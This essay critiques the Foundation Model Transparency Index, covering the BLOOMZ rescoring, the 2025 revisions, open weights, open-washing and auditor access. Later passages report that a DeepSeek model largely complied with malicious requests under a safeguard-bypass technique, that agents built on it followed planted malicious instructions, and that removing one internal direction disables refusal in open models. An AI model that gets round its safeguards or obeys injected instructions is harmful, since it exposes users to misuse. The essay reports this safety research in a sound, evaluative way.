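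Critics of the index count more than ten questions that do not fit models released for research under a permissive licence, such as BLOOMZ, the BigScience model for which the index scored Hugging Face. Two of these questions concern the number of people the model affects and the share of its applications in each market sector. Hugging Face had no way of knowing either, and the critics say that secretly tracking downloads to find out would have betrayed its users' trust.

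Machine learning researchers usually call a project transparent when it releases its model, data and evaluation procedures. The critics estimate that a project could release all three and still score as low as 30 on the index. GPT-4 scored 48, but the critics would give it zero from a researcher's point of view because OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model.

About 21 of GPT-4's 48 points came from the downstream domain. GPT-4 also earned half the points for "model basics", but three of those six questions cover the types of input, the types of output and whether the main facts appear together in one document. A company can answer all three without revealing how it built the model. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Bommasani and colleagues defend the downstream questions by arguing that AI affects society most directly through its use. The score of 48 is therefore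 defensible as a measure of what OpenAI told the public about its product, but it is a badly misleading measure of how well researchers could study GPT-4.

### One point or six

The critics' most specific complaint is that the 2023 index gave only three of its 100 points to what they call the two most fundamental questions of transparency, with one point for full access to the model and two for access to the training data.

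The index team replied, in correspondence that the critics quote, that six indicators reward a developer for releasing weights: full access to the model, basic access to it, the procedure for getting access, version numbering, a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. The critics found that OpenAI had earned all of these except full access for GPT-4 without releasing its weights. The team's count of six and the critics' count of one are both accurate, but only the critics' count shows how much the index distinguishes an open developer from a closed one.

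The critics also made a mistake. An earlier version of the critique, which Lambert (2023) sent to newsletter subscribers as *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, says the index does not reward releasing weights at all. The version on EleutherAI's blog acknowledges that the index awards a point for full access and apologises for the oversight.

Giving weights more points would also make the index less able to show whether open developers disclose more, because its scores would depend more on openness itself. In 2025 the open group led by 15.1 points, one of which came from releasing weights. If releasing weights had earned ten points, the lead would have been 24.1 without any company disclosing more. A ranking of how useful releases are to researchers could reasonably count weights that heavily, but it would be a poor tool for comparing open and closed developers.

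### Rescoring BLOOMZ

BLOOMZ is the critics' main example. The index gave it 53 points, and the critics gave it 85%. They disclose that they worked on the project or belong to institutions that did. Four of the BLOOMZ paper's 19 authors were affiliated with Hugging Face and three with EleutherAI. The index team also had ties to BigScience, the collaboration that made BLOOMZ from its model BLOOM. Bommasani helped design BigScience's data governance, and Shayne Longpre, another index author, contributed to BLOOM.

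Some of the critics' corrections concern facts. The scorers gave BLOOMZ no point for disclosing who owned the computers that trained it, but the critics say this information is in the BLOOMZ paper, which the model's documentation links to. They make the same complaint about details of the training data. If they are right, the scorers missed public information that their own rules allowed them to count. The critics also say the scorers wrongly withheld at least seven points by overlooking the model's licence, which restricts how people may use it.

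Other corrections depend on whether a developer's silence should count against it. More than ten questions assumed that a developer stores or sells its users' data, and BLOOMZ lost points on seven of them. The index team replied that it would give the points to any developer that said it did neither. The critics answered that researchers cannot be expected to deny in advance everything they might later be accused of. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar argument to the index team's about monitoring, writing that an open developer can be fully transparent by saying whether and how it tracks the use of its model. A developer can do that in a few sentences once it knows the question. The critics' objection was strong in 2023, because nobody outside the team had seen the questions when the developers wrote their documents. It became much weaker in 2024, when companies could answer every question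 directly.

The newsletter version also describes a problem with the questions about data workers' pay and location. A small group of named people did the data work for BLOOMZ, so answering might have exposed an individual's salary.

If the critics' score for BLOOMZ is taken as 85 points, the open developers' 2023 average rises from 51 to 62 and their lead over closed developers from 20 points to 31. But the first version of the critics' text gave BLOOMZ 87%, so their score also rested on judgement, and they published a full rescoring only for BLOOMZ. They say they found similar errors for other models, and correcting those might have raised the closed developers' scores too.

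### Writing for the score

The critics also expected companies to game the index, which would favor those with more money. A large company could hire people to write something on each of the 100 subjects, whether or not anyone found it useful, while a small research group could not. Bommasani and colleagues concede that companies with larger legal and documentation teams are likely to do better, and that a company could collect easy points without becoming meaningfully more open. A company that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that paid $20 without disclosing it would not. Lambert reports that Longpre privately acknowledged flaws in the method and said the team had preferred to do something despite them.

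The 2025 results support only part of the prediction. In the published company scores, the six established technology firms averaged 41 points and the seven startups 40, so size alone did not lead to a high score. (Wan and colleagues report a wider gap, which does not match those scores.) Companies do write for the scorers, however. Almost all of IBM's answers copy the format of the sample answers the index team supplied. This isn't necessarily bad, since IBM's answers contain facts no other company gave, but it means that the wording of a question now influences what a company publishes.

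### What the 2025 revision changed

Wan and colleagues thank Lambert for reviewing the 2025 indicators, along with Ben Brooks and Stephen Casper, a researcher who has written about access for AI auditors. Reviewing the indicators does not mean they endorsed them, but some of the changes match the 2023 objections.

| Objection in 2023 | Treatment in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Questions about reasons for suspensions and appeals suit only hosted services | Replaced by questions on how often companies enforce their rules and how the rules vary by region |
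| Developers who rent computers may not know their energy use | A point for saying so and naming the supplier that knows |
| Researchers have no agreed tests of "trustworthiness" | Merged into the questions on risk |
| A developer that has received no government inquiries scores zero unless it says so | Question dropped |
| Two questions cover access to the same data | One question on outside access, and a new one on whether outsiders could replicate the data |
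| Nobody can reliably detect text written by a model | Question kept |
| Only one point depends on releasing weights | No change |

The team also tightened its standard for reproducible evaluations. A company must now publish both the code and the prompts (the exact questions put to the model) for an evaluation to count as reproducible. Only AI21 Labs and IBM met this standard for tests of capabilities. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta did not, although they had published their models' weights.

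The critics' complaint about the weighting still applies, because weights and training data remain worth about three points: one for open weights, one for giving an outside party access to the data, and one for describing the data well enough to replicate it. Developers can earn a fourth point by releasing the code to train and run the model. IBM earned all four, and the other open developers earned only the point for weights.

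Their complaint about the index's purpose is somewhat weaker now. They had written that if the team wanted to evaluate services, it should say so. Wan and colleagues now describe the index as a measure of AI companies, and have added questions on organization charts and product plans. They also no longer judge research collaborations by standards meant for businesses, because the 2025 edition leaves out non-profit and academic developers.

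### What outsiders can do with the weights

The argument about points is part of a broader one about evidence. Critics at EleutherAI argue that without the weights and data, outsiders must take a company's word for many of the claims it makes about its own model. Lambert defines transparency as "openness in good faith" and objects to comparing open and closed models directly when outsiders cannot check most of what closed developers say.

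For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, downloaded the weights of DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers for an evaluation it published in September 2025. When the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models tested for comparison. Software agents built on that version were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

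Neither result strictly required the weights. The testers sent prompts and read the answers, much as they did when testing closed American models through APIs. But with the weights, they didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, didn't have to send it their questions, and could keep testing a version that the company couldn't alter. They could also examine the model without any filters that DeepSeek's own service might add.

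Some findings depend on access to the weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied the internal activity of 13 open chat models. They found a single pattern in each model that controlled whether it refused harmful requests, and when they removed it, the models largely stopped refusing. Nobody could have done this by sending questions to a chatbot. The result also shows a risk of releasing weights, since anyone with the files can disable the safeguards in the same way.

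### What the weights leave out

Outsiders can test how a released model behaves, but the weights do not list its training data, which makes the results harder to interpret. A model trained on the test questions may score well because it memorized the answers. Measuring this overlap properly requires searching the training data for the questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies, including the five with open weights, adequately disclosed the overlap. Researchers can look for indirect signs, such as a model completing a test question from its first few words, but finding none does not prove that the questions were absent from the training data.

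Weights also reveal nothing about how many people use a model or for what.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, adopted a definition of open source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to publish data they cannot legally share. Releasing only the weights falls well short of the definition. Wan and colleagues cite the definition as a reason for their stricter rules on reproducibility.

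Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University, call the gap between the label and the practice "open-washing". In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), they assessed more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including data, code, documentation and licensing. They concluded that many systems described as open source were "open weight" at best, and that providers were avoiding scrutiny by withholding information about training data. BLOOMZ ranked near the top and ChatGPT at the bottom. Their method records partial openness, whereas the index scores each indicator zero or one. It suits the 2023 critics' question, but would do little to help a business compare two closed services.

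The charge of open-washing applies to companies that release only one part of a project but claim the credit due to a fully open one. It does not undermine the case for releasing weights. The audit of 41 releases found the same gap between what companies claimed and what they released.

### Access for selected auditors

A company can let outsiders examine a model closely without releasing it to the public. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity, so the auditor can search for failures more efficiently, study how they arise, and retrain the model to see what abilities its safeguards hide. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and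 results of the company's internal tests.

Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need more than black-box access, and that companies can give auditors this greater access without publishing the model. Auditors could work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, under contracts like those financial auditors sign. They could learn more than members of the public who download the weights, because they could also inspect the data.

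This arrangement would answer the main security objection to open weights, but auditors would again need the company's permission. A company can choose a friendly auditor, limit the time or scope of the work, or decide which findings to publish. Wan and colleagues point to unresolved doubts about the independence of contracted evaluators and to a lack of common standards for their work. A legally required audit by someone the company did not choose would be more credible than one the company arranged.

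Five of the 13 companies named the outside evaluators they had contracted to assess risks: AI21 Labs and IBM, which are open, and Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are closed. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone special access to their models and how many users received it. The index gives points for telling the public about such arrangements, so a thorough but secret audit would earn nothing. That rule makes sense for an index of public information, but it means that a company with a low score may still have had outsiders examine its model.

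### Who needs which information

Released weights benefit researchers most directly. Researchers can repeat experiments on a fixed model, alter it and examine its internals, but they also need the data and training code to explain where its abilities came from. A longer usage policy may earn a developer the same point on the index, but it doesn't help researchers do this work.

Business customers need to know whether a model's training data exposes them to copyright claims, how it performed in risk tests, and when it will change. Six companies in the 2025 index, including Amazon and DeepSeek, disclosed no adequate protocol for new versions. This matters more to Amazon's customers, because a business that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights can keep using the old model indefinitely. Large customers can demand information privately as a condition of buying, but Bommasani and colleagues urge them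 to negotiate contracts that also require the developer to publish it.

Regulators can sometimes compel a company to hand over confidential records, so they depend less on voluntary publication. Released weights still help them check those records, and they let a government with no authority over DeepSeek test its models. But a regulator investigating copyright or energy use would learn little from running the model.

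Most people will never open a weights file. They benefit when researchers and journalists use one to expose a fault, but many of their own questions are about the service. For example, Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI did not explain in their privacy policies whether deleting a user's data also removes it from the training data. Two of those five companies had released the weights of their flagship models.
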